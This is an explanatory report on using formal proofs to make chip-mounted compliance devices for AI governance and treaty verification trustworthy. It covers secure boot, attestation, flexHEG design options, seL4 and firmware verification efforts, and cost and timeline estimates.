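# Formally verified components for AI chip governance and treaty verification

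## Background: checks built into AI chips, and what a formal proof is

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for building compliance checks into the chips that train and run AI systems. A chip with such checks could report where it is, how much computation it has done, or whether it is running approved code. In some versions, it would stop working when its licence ran out. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a written specification. It matters here because a chip's report is only as trustworthy as the code and circuitry that produced it, and the government reading the report may distrust the chip's owner, its maker, or both.

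### Why chips, and why nobody can simply inspect them

Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. They are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, and a frontier developer needs a great many of them. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* puts the number at tens of thousands for training an advanced system, too many to buy or run inconspicuously. This makes chips much easier to regulate than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

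Outsiders can also roughly count the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that hardware on that scale needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the computing power at the end of 2025, so an inspector would have few owners to deal with.

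The count is uncertain, though, because it relies on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were running. The difference comes from an assumption that chips take a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation. That gap of 4 million is large compared with the tens of thousands needed for a training run. Even a perfect inventory would not show what the chips were doing.

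Finding that out by ordinary inspection means looking inside the data centre, at models, training data and methods that companies and governments guard closely. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that rival states are each reluctant to restrain themselves without assurance about the other, yet the openness needed for that assurance could expose national secrets and speed up the transfer of technology to a competitor. A neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only a verdict would solve the problem, but they think one that every major power would trust would be extremely difficult to find or create.

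A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a device meant to do the inspector's job. It pairs an AI chip with a small, auditable guarantee processor inside a casing that detects tampering. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares its effect to that of the odometer on the used-car market, where the seller can show how far a car has gone without the buyer having to take anyone's word for it. People do wind odometers back, so the comparison also extends to tampering, though IFP does not take it that far.

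### Firmware, secure boot, root of trust, attestation

Chip makers already sell most of the parts from which such a device would start.

Firmware is low-level code, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change much of what the device does and what it reports about itself.

Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid cryptographic signature. Each stage checks the next stage's signature before handing over control, and the process halts if a check fails.

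That chain begins with the root of trust, a small hardware block that holds the device's secret keys and checks the first code the device runs. Nothing runs earlier that could check the root of trust itself, so designers build it into the silicon, where ordinary software can't reach it.

In attestation, a device reports what code or configuration it is running and signs the report with a key held in its hardware. Typically, the device computes and signs a short fingerprint of its firmware, and a remote party compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. A match shows which code the device is running, but not whether that code works correctly.

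*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how these features are already in everyday use. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report warns that commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Any government trying to cheat on chips it owns would be that kind of attacker.

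### A proof about one small function

Take one of the smallest pieces of such a device that matters, the function that decides whether to install a firmware update. It must never approve an unsigned one. Suppose that a library routine called `check` compares a signature with the public key stored on the device. It returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if the data is too garbled to process. A programmer writes:

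```
approve(update, signature):
    r = check(KEY, update, signature)
    if r != 0: return YES
    return NO
```

This code is the implementation. The specification is the exact statement of what it must do, here that for every update $u$ and every signature $s$

$$\text{approve}(u,s)=\text{YES}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{check}(\text{KEY},u,s)=1.$$

A proof is a chain of steps leading from the code to that statement. Only one line returns YES, and the function reaches it only when `r` is not 0. The last step requires `r` to be 1, but `r` could also be −1, in which case the function would approve invalid input. A verification tool would stop at this step and flag the missing case. Once the programmer changes the condition to `r == 1`, the proof succeeds and covers every possible update and signature.

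The faulty version would pass tests with a thousand correctly signed updates and a thousand wrongly signed ones, and would fail only if a tester thought to give it nonsense. Testing every possible input is infeasible. One common type of signature is 64 bytes long, which allows $2^{512}$ values, and a machine running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried only about $2^{88}$ of them. If a saboteur made the function accept one secret value, testing would almost certainly miss it. Testing does have one advantage over proof, because it exercises the real device, including the effects of the compiler and silicon, while a proof concerns a mathematical description.

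In an audit, a person reads the source code. A good auditor would probably catch the −1, but might miss it when tired and hundreds of pages in. A careful saboteur would plant this kind of error because it looks like an honest mistake. Auditors can also notice problems that nobody thought to cover in a specification. But an audit produces an expert's opinion, so a rival government has to trust that expert or send its own.

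A machine-readable proof needs no such trust in its author. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to the checker for Metamath, a system of formal mathematics: it is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is the hard part, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. So the proof itself can come from anywhere, an AI system or the other side's laboratory included. Three hundred lines is short enough for a ministry to write its own checker. (Not every tool is so economical. Some verify code by exhaustive automatic analysis and ask the user to trust a large solver program, unless the solver also writes out a proof for a small checker to confirm.)

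The proof about `approve` also assumes that `check` is correct, that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, that `KEY` is the right key, that the compiler produced machine code that matches the source, and that the processor runs that code as its manual describes. The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the security claim to hold, including these assumptions. Further proofs can shrink it, for instance by covering `check` or the compiler. No proof about source code can establish that the installed chip matches its design.

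The specification may also be too weak. A function that always returns NO satisfies the line above, but would leave the chip without security patches. A function that accepts a properly signed update from two years ago with a known security hole satisfies it too. In the flexHEG design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each update carry the signatures of a quorum, $k$ out of $n$ authorised parties. The specification then has to require $k$ *different* signers. Without the word "different", a function could be proved correct and still let one state rewrite the rules for everybody by signing $k$ times. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification, with AI systems helping to look for omissions.

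### How the proposal took shape

*Provably safe systems* also applied the idea to hardware. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, proposed "provably compliant hardware", which provably meets a formal specification. One example is a GPU that runs only programs that come with a proof of their own compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted powerful AI systems themselves to run as proved programs, and expected that these would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered far too messy to verify. The chip proposals of the following years require a proof only for a small gatekeeper beside the neural network, not for the network itself.

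In January 2024, CNAS proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. It was responding to problems with export controls, which it considered hard to enforce (smuggling had already begun) and costly to American firms. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and that physical security would be the main difficulty. It thought few governments would need to agree, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lay within a small number of allied countries. However, Epoch AI's list of major vendors includes Huawei, and the allies have no say over what a Chinese firm builds into its chips.

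A RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, appeared in the same month. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to exempt items from export control. The idea is that chips with the right safeguards might be exported to places where ordinary chips may not. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a minimal licensing scheme that a firmware update could add to existing chips, possibly within a year if they had some fairly common security features.

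The exporting government issues export licences, but in an agreement between rivals neither side would let the other hold that power. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* addressed this harder case. It set two requirements: no one should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and the parties should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Its forecasts were optimistic, with compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 and no need for chip registries or even human inspections. It did not cover the security of the assembly chain. The longer interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August, reintroduced some inspection, since all parties would have to be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain, perhaps through random checks.

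Three reports commissioned by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, followed in 2025: an overview, a study of technical options and a study of uses in international security. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues loosened the original idea by making both enforcement and the destruction of a chip after tampering optional. A device could simply verify claims its owner wished to make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise presented location reports partly as a convenience for owners, who could use them to show that their chips had not reached a restricted buyer.

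Estimates of feasibility vary widely. IFP proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million, after which industry could take over. Estimates from the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale to "total impossibility".

The flexHEG texts rest the parties' trust mainly on open designs and outside audits. The memo does speak of a "cryptographically certified firmware layer", but certification of that kind is a signature, which shows who approved the code and leaves open whether the code is right. Formal proof is a candidate for filling that gap. The argument that it could make a chip's report believable to a government whose rival owns the chip has four premises:

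1. The critical components are small enough to prove. These are the start-up code, the update check, the monitoring code on the guarantee processor and the circuits beneath them; the AI model and most of the data centre's software can stay unproved.
2. AI makes the proofs cheap. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems asked to produce formally verified code succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.
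3. Rivals can check the proofs themselves. Each side runs its own checker on its own computers and needs no confidence in the other's engineers.
4. Other means can close the remaining physical and political gaps. Candidates include casings that detect tampering, inspection of factories and shipments, and an agreed rule on whose signatures can change the firmware.

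## The parts of a chip-mounted compliance device

How the device divides up its work determines whether its critical parts are small enough to prove correct. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) breaks the flexHEG design into its parts, starting from 25 goals. Thirteen cover what the device must do and withstand. For example, it needs access to the accelerator's data, an accurate clock and a secure way to accept updates, and it must have no hidden channel for surveillance. The other twelve cover cost, power, cooling, reliability, compatibility and delivery dates. These goals may well determine whether anyone installs the device, but proofs don't help meet them. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary use, 5 per cent where regulations require the device, and 20 per cent where the leadership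 is committed to it.

A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through a component called the interlock. Sensors detect tampering, and circuits respond by erasing keys or destroying the chip. Petrie and colleagues put these sensors and circuits in a system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set off the destruction remotely.

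### One block of data, from cable to certificate

For example, accelerator A might send a block of gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model during training, to accelerator B in the same cluster. Each accelerator has its own enclosure, interlock and guarantee processor.

Before device A can send gradients to device B, the two need a shared key. The operator declares a map of which devices may send data to which. A's guarantee processor reads its recipients from the map and looks up their public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority, which can refuse. It then generates a random session key and sends each recipient a copy encrypted with that recipient's public key. B's guarantee processor decrypts the session key and loads it into the circuit that will handle incoming data. The choice of lookup matters politically because using an outside authority gives it a log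 of every cluster and a veto over who joins, which a local table does not.

The block now travels along the cable encrypted with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides the data and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. B's interlock decrypts the block, checks the tag and places the contents in a buffer. The guarantee processor can read a small part of the buffer before the block goes on to the accelerator's memory.

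Once the block is on the accelerator, the interlock cannot directly observe what happens to it. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred version, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks and writing the answer to a given location, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the answers. They would like this processor to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated computing units) on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but they would accept less.

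Even for an H100, the generation before Blackwell, one part in 192 of the peak rate of 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second is about ten trillion operations a second. OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust design that Petrie and Aarne suggest as a possible foundation, is far slower than that. The guarantee processor would probably need a bank of arithmetic circuits beside its small control core. A proof would have to cover those circuits too, though their repetitive structure helps.

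B's result leaves by the same route, encrypted with B's session key. At the end of the job, the guarantee processor can also sign a certificate with a private key held inside the enclosure. The certificate might state that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation. The model and its training code stay secret, and the owner chooses whether to show the certificate to anyone.

Several steps on this route suit formal proof very well. AES-GCM requires a fresh number, called a nonce, for each message under a given key, and a single repeat could let an attacker work out the key. Ruling out repeats means covering every possible sequence of messages, restarts and power cuts. A proof can do this, which testing cannot, provided it correctly models what the hardware does when the power fails.

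Other weaknesses are part of the design, so proving that the code meets its specification would not remove them. Training often involves sending the same data to many recipients, so A saves work by using one session key for all of them. Anyone who breaks into B, one of those recipients, can read what A sends to the others and forge messages in A's name. If the specification required only a valid tag on every message, the code could satisfy it and still accept the forgeries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally sign a digest of its past traffic with its private key, which B doesn't have.

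A proof can establish what the interlock's circuit does with data that reaches it, but not whether the device meets the requirement that "all data must pass through the interlock". Someone has to inspect the board to check whether a second wire lets data bypass the interlock.

### Where the guarantee processor could sit

The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator's arithmetic, the more it can check and the more traffic it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory traffic at about 3,000 gigabytes a second. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, carries 900, and PCIe, the slower connection that leads towards the wider network, carries 128.

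They estimate the cost of encrypting each kind of traffic by counting operations. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag adds half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of an H100's computing power is then

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{bytes per second}\times 75}{1.98\times 10^{15}},$$

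or about 3 per cent for NVLink, 11 per cent for memory and 0.5 per cent for PCIe.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. The denominator is a peak rate for matrix multiplication, which a cipher can't use directly, and a dedicated encryption circuit would be much more efficient than general-purpose hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the loss of performance from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open engineering question that the published literature has yet to address. The estimate above partly addresses it, but is only an estimate. If the 11 per cent figure proved accurate, encrypting memory traffic would use more of a chip's computing capacity than owners are likely to accept without strong political backing.

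Petrie and Aarne also describe a scheme that reduces the work by authenticating only a pseudo-random selection of the data blocks. The designer can choose the size of the reduction, but the traffic is no longer secret, and an attacker has some chance of altering a block unnoticed. They admit that this makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about. The theorem would also be weaker and more awkward, because it would give only a probability that no altered block gets through, not a guarantee.

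They consider four main places for the guarantee processor.

| Place | Data within reach | Ease of audit | Ease of retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Nearly everything on the chip, over signals that are hard to tamper with | Poor, since designs are proprietary; a separate open-source block would help | New circuits impossible; existing cores could take new firmware if the maker cooperates |
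| High-bandwidth memory (the stacks beside the accelerator that hold weights and gradients) | The state of the workload, including snapshots | Better, since the circuits would be simpler than most of the accelerator | Impossible; current memory has little or no programmable processing |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, plus the accelerator's memory through direct reads | Fairly good, since a card is simpler than a CPU | Good; some operators already substitute their own |
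| Server management module | Power use and board status, perhaps memory; off the main data path, so easier to deceive | Good, if a dedicated open design replaces the module | Best; it plugs in |

The die offers the best access to data, and some of the formal verification work there may already be done. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control cores on each GPU, and one group of them has access to the whole chip. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on these cores appears to be formally verified already. But if the code is proprietary, a rival government can't run its own checker on it and has to take Nvidia's word that it is verified.

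Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card. Amazon uses its own cards in its version of the NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. Its Nitro system already relies on the card as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Modern cards also include encryption hardware that runs at up to 100 gigabytes a second.

Inside an NVL72 rack, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink through dedicated switches, and the network cards handle traffic with other racks. An interlock on a network card would therefore miss most of the accelerators' traffic. It could read their memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those reads as they pass through other components. Another option in the design is to put the whole rack in one enclosure and treat it as a single device. The network cards would then be at the device's boundary,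 but technicians would have trouble reaching a failed part. The rack also has a separate network for storage and the internet, and another for management, and both would need guarding.

### Software, firmware, retrofit or new silicon

The quickest version needs no new hardware and runs on the server's ordinary processors inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software loaded and the data fed in, and an auditor later compares the record with the developer's logs. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on products of this kind when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The signed record is weaker evidence than the Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* suggests when it describes the result as "unfalsifiable cryptographic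 proof" that a model came from particular code and data. Petrie and Aarne think TEEs are probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access, and nothing stops the owner from running a second, unrecorded job on the same chips. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may still be good enough for a domestic regulator, because a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide at home.

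A firmware version of the device reprograms the control processors already on the accelerator. Secure boot blocks unsigned code, and rollback protection blocks older versions with known vulnerabilities. Chip makers already restrict what buyers can do in this way. For example, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* mentions that Nvidia limits cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs to keep them available for gamers. The chip maker has to sign the firmware, so its cooperation is essential. The firmware version is also vulnerable to voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply just as the processor checks a signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make an invalid signature pass. A formal proof that the signature check is correct doesn't rule out this attack, because the proof assumes that the processor works correctly.

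Firmware and software together can give some control over future use. The firmware would periodically require a new licence, which the authority would issue only after auditors had received evidence from the software that earlier work followed the rules.

A retrofitted version adds a separately made device to an existing accelerator. It could replace the network card or plug into a spare slot (an NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all). This would suit countries that can't buy the newest Nvidia chips. However, the added device needs its own secure supply chain, and an attacker can disconnect it more easily than a built-in one.

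Integrated hardware puts the new circuits on the accelerator's board or on the die. The on-die version is the hardest to evade because one manufacturing step produces both the accelerator and its guarantee processor, so smugglers can't divert chips before the processor is added. It is also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to get the changes into all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts active work. Ansari takes CNAS's development estimate and adds four years for wide enough deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

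Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. Integrated hardware would have missed that date. Even if a manufacturer had begun when their study appeared in April 2025, it would not have displaced older chips before about the end of 2028, and older chips would stay useful for longer if growth in computing power slowed. They estimated that firmware or a retrofit would take 2 to 4 years if integration proved straightforward, so even the shortest estimate would only just have met the 2027 goal.

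The labour is modest by the standards of the chip industry. Petrie and Aarne outline an outside programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that it would take 2 to 4 person-years to study existing processors, then 10 to 40 to design the guarantee processor as a block that others could build into their chips. A tamper-evident enclosure would add 2 to 10 person-years, describing and checking workloads about 24, and automatic checks of the rules 14 or more. The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of integrating the parts. Their plan also leaves out formal proof, which would require additional labour.

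### What builders have made so far

Actual spending started well below that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, $2.7 million of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for two projects, one on security layers and one on standards, and Amodo Design $1.23 million. The University of Southern California was to receive $512,000 and TamperSec, a company that makes enclosures, $461,000. Other universities and institutes were to receive smaller sums. The fund cautioned that some of the grants might not go through.

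Petrie and colleagues reported in August 2024 that a hardware proof of concept was under way. It used off-the-shelf components and open-source designs and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of that for the AI processor. It wasn't meant to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that took high-resolution readings of an accelerator's power use. Such readings are hard to falsify without physical modification and can help show what kind of job a chip is running. But a power meter sits beside the data path, so it can't block or encrypt anything.

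Builders claim somewhat more for their own work. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's enclosures prevent nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. A team listed in the PL Network directory reports that it has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither account includes independent test results, and a working demonstration is weak evidence that a device meant to resist tampering by a state can do so.

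Ansari's April 2026 survey is less optimistic. It classes on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, citing an earlier assessment by Barnett and colleagues for this. This doesn't quite contradict the existence of a funded demonstrator, because a demonstrator need not meter a frontier accelerator in a way its owner can't defeat.

### Which parts admit a proof

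In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, pointed to HACMS as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. The American defence research agency DARPA ran this programme from 2013 to 2017. Dalrymple's requirements for flexHEG also include protection against physical and electromagnetic attack, but HACMS is no precedent for that because it was a software programme.

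Petrie and Aarne worry that a state taking part in the design could plant weaknesses in components that are hard to verify formally, such as an enclosure that gives way to a particular laser, or an interlock whose wires influence one another electrically under special conditions. The interlock's logic is well suited to formal proof, but the proof would miss this attack because a description of the logic doesn't include voltages leaking between neighbouring wires. For the same reason, most parts of the device need more than one kind of evidence. The table below omits the choice of who holds the keys for approving updates, because no technical evidence can settle it.

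| Part | Proof | Measurement and testing | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up and update code | Accepts only properly approved versions | Resistance to voltage glitches | Sampled chips contain the published start-up code |
| Rule-checking code | Applies the written rule to the data it receives | False alarms; disguised workloads that slip through | None beyond the processor it runs on |
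| Guarantee processor | Circuit design carries out its instructions correctly | Speed, faults, leakage of secrets through power use | Scans of random samples match the design |
| Interlock | Releases only data that has passed the required checks | Throughput, delay, electrical interference | No other route leads to the accelerator |
| Encryption circuits | Compute the cipher correctly and never reuse a nonce | Leakage through power use or radio emissions | Sampled circuits match the design |
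| Clock and random number generator | Code handles their output correctly | Drift; quality of the randomness | No substituted or altered parts |
| Accelerator | None in this design, which treats it as a black box | Recomputed samples of its results; power readings | Chip and memory are the declared ones |
| Enclosure and tamper sensors | Only the logic that decides when to respond | Trial attacks; false alarms; cooling | Casing and seals are intact |
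| Assembly and shipping | None | Electrical tests of finished units | Random checks of factories and deliveries |

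## Proving boot, isolation and update firmware

The guarantee processor's reports depend on a layer of code that starts the device, keeps other programs out of the monitor's memory, guards the keys and installs updates. This layer has to guarantee at least four things:

1. The processor starts only code that the authorised parties have approved.
2. No other program can alter the monitor's code or data.
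3. The secret keys do not leak through the software interface, whatever requests a program sends.
4. Nobody can reinstall an old release once the device has moved to a newer one.

Key secrecy is the hardest of these to define. If a program changes the monitor's memory, a comparison of the memory before and after will show it. A leak leaves no such trace, because a number in a reply may or may not have come from the key. The usual definition therefore compares two devices that are identical except for their secret keys, $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$. For every sequence of requests $q$, their outputs must match:

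$$\text{out}(\kappa,q)=\text{out}(\kappa',q).$$

The device's signatures have to depend on the key, so a real specification exempts them and relies on cryptography to stop anyone from recovering the key from a signature.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can undo every other protection. seL4 is a very small kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart. A guarantee processor needs that separation if it runs anything besides the monitor. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification describes.

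The method is called refinement. It treats the C program and the specification as two machines and defines a relation $R$ that holds when a state $s$ of the program corresponds to a state $\sigma$ of the specification. The proof then shows that, for every step the program can take, the specification allows a matching one:

$$s\,R\,\sigma\;\wedge\;s\to s'\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\sigma'.\;\;\sigma\to\sigma'\;\wedge\;s'\,R\,\sigma'.$$

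Klein and colleagues did this twice, first between the abstract specification and a detailed design, then between the design and the C code. In their model, user programs can do anything, so the theorem covers malicious ones. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and it cannot be compromised by a buffer overflow or a malformed request.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6. It also noted that conventional high-assurance certification would have cost $87 million by an industry rule of thumb, and would have given far less assurance.

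Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest. The earlier design stage had led to about 500 changes in the two upper layers, roughly half of them related to bugs. Some of these bugs were missing checks on user input, like the unhandled −1 in the `approve` function at the start.

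seL4's theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which is awkward for a compliance device because the first property on the list is about booting. Klein and colleagues attribute this to limited resources and note that they had verified the design of the boot code in an earlier version. There are precedents for proving start-up code. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, by Beyer, Chien and colleagues, lists other work on boot loaders, including a 2021 study that applied automatic analysis to boot code from Amazon's data centres.

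A proof that code matches its specification does not rule out bugs in the specification, as Klein and colleagues concede. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and is much easier to reason about. The group later gave a better answer by proving that the specification has the security properties users want. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much effort each step took.

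| What the theorem establishes | Effort | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The C code follows the abstract specification | About 20 person-years, tools included | Correct compiler, hardware, assembly, cache handling and boot code |
| No program gains authority, or changes memory, beyond what a written policy allows | 7.4 person-months | As above; the initial set-up matches the policy; devices cannot access memory directly |
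| No program learns information that the policy withholds from it | About 41 person-months | As above; interrupts off except for the timer; leaks through timing not covered |

(Later work on the compiled program replaced trust in the compiler with trust in a checking tool.)

The proof about authority and memory establishes the second property on the list. It took little effort because the team proved it about the short specification, and refinement then extended the result to the C code. A guarantee processor could use this result directly, with a policy that gives the monitor its own memory and gives no other program the right to write there. The theorem would then cover any program loaded later, including one written to attack the monitor.

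Secrecy doesn't carry over so easily, because a program can meet its specification and still leak a secret. Suppose that a specification allows a public variable to be set to either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, meets the specification but reveals the secret. The nonces that the interlock's encryption needs present the same problem. If the specification requires only a number that the device hasn't used before, code that returns part of the secret key as its first nonce satisfies it. To prevent such leaks, the seL4 team had to remove every free choice of this kind that a program could observe, and rewrite the kernel's scheduler. The secrecy proofs took about 20 of the 41 person-months, and most of the rest went to changing the specification and repairing older proofs.

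The conditions in the table's last column matter as much as the theorems. Direct memory access allows a device to read or write memory without going through the processor. Network cards routinely do this, and Petrie and Aarne would like to put the guarantee processor in the network card. seL4's isolation theorem would not apply there unless its proof were extended to the circuits that limit which memory each device can reach. Timing is also a problem, because an attacker may learn something about a key from how long the device takes to use it. In 2014 Klein and colleagues called their secrecy theorem the strongest evidence so far for a general-purpose kernel, but "not an iron-clad statement of security".

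Proofs also need maintenance. By 2014 the group had spent almost a decade maintaining proofs and specifications for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, and these had reached 480,000 lines. FlexHEG is meant to be flexible, so its code will change, and each change to proved code can break proofs elsewhere. Designers can limit this by keeping the rules that governments are likely to renegotiate in a parameter file, separate from the kernel. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes to such a file, within a fixed range, might need fewer signatures than a full update. If the original proof covers every value in the range, changing a value requires no new proof.

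### The vendor's own firmware

Even a proved kernel usually runs on top of unproved code. Castes, Costa and colleagues point out in *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor* (2025) that seL4 assumes the firmware beneath it is correct. On most systems with trusted execution environments (TEEs), the software that enforces isolation either shares the processor's highest privilege level with the manufacturer's firmware or runs at a lower one. That firmware can be very large (more than a million lines of C for one Arm server processor), and vendors often supply it without source code.

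Castes and colleagues built Miralis, a small program that takes over the highest privilege level and runs the vendor's firmware as an ordinary program. When the firmware tries to execute a privileged instruction, the processor hands control to Miralis, which either imitates the instruction's effect or blocks it. The team used an automatic tool to check the code that does this, about 2,100 lines, and the memory protection against an executable description of the processor. These checks exposed 21 bugs during development, including out-of-bounds memory accesses and lost interrupts. The team did not attempt a full proof of security, and Miralis's threat model excludes physical attacks and any firmware running on other processors in the machine.

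Miralis works on processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, but it wouldn't work on Arm, where some instructions behave differently at lower privilege without alerting the monitor. The control cores on Nvidia's GPUs are reportedly based on RISC-V, but Castes and colleagues tested only two general-purpose boards, which are very different from a GPU. For flexHEG, the problem they describe mostly supports using a separate guarantee processor with its own small firmware, because adding a monitor to existing vendor firmware would bring all of that firmware into the trusted computing base.

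Nvidia writes some of the security firmware on its GPUs in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that comes with proof tools. With little extra work, these tools can show that a program never reads uninitialised data or writes past the end of a buffer. To prove that a function does the right thing, engineers must first write a specification of what it should do. Code without these memory errors can still approve an unsigned update, so a foreign government that wanted to check Nvidia's proofs would need the specification as well as the source code.

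### Firmware for confidential computing at Arm and Intel

Arm and Intel both make processors that protect a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator. The task resembles flexHEG's, since in both cases the firmware must keep out the person who controls the machine.

On Arm, the Realm Management Monitor enforces the separation. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that an early prototype keeps protected virtual machines confidential and intact, even though untrusted software decides which memory they receive. The proof covers C and assembly code together, and several processor cores running at once, whereas the seL4 theorems of 2009 leave assembly code unproved and deal with one core. Beyer and colleagues note that Li's approach, which uses the interactive proof system Coq, takes a lot of manual work. Another group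 applied two automatic analysers to Arm's reference implementation and generated the conditions to be checked from a machine-readable specification. This matters for a treaty because two governments could debate that one specification and use software to turn it into thousands of checks.

Intel's equivalent is the TDX Module, which runs in the processor's most privileged mode and offers 108 functions to outside software. Beyer and colleagues tested whether off-the-shelf analysers could verify the production code without changes. They derived 418 verification tasks from 22 of the functions, which took ten to twelve person-months.

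One of the functions takes a memory address and configures a virtual machine's private encryption key. A typical task sets up an invalid request, leaves the rest of the relevant state unconstrained, calls the function and checks that it returns the error code Intel's specification prescribes. Other tasks check that certain registers stay unchanged. The researchers replaced any special hardware a function uses with a stand-in that can return any value. This is safe because a property that holds for every possible return value also holds for the real one, but it can produce false alarms. The researchers also had to interpret the specification where it was ambiguous or incomplete.

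Six analysers had an hour of processor time for each task. Together they solved 245 tasks, or 59 per cent. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while CPAchecker, UAutomizer and Mopsa solved none. For these runs, the researchers used each tool's built-in command to treat a large data structure as "any possible value". When they used two generic methods instead, the totals fell to 41 and 2.

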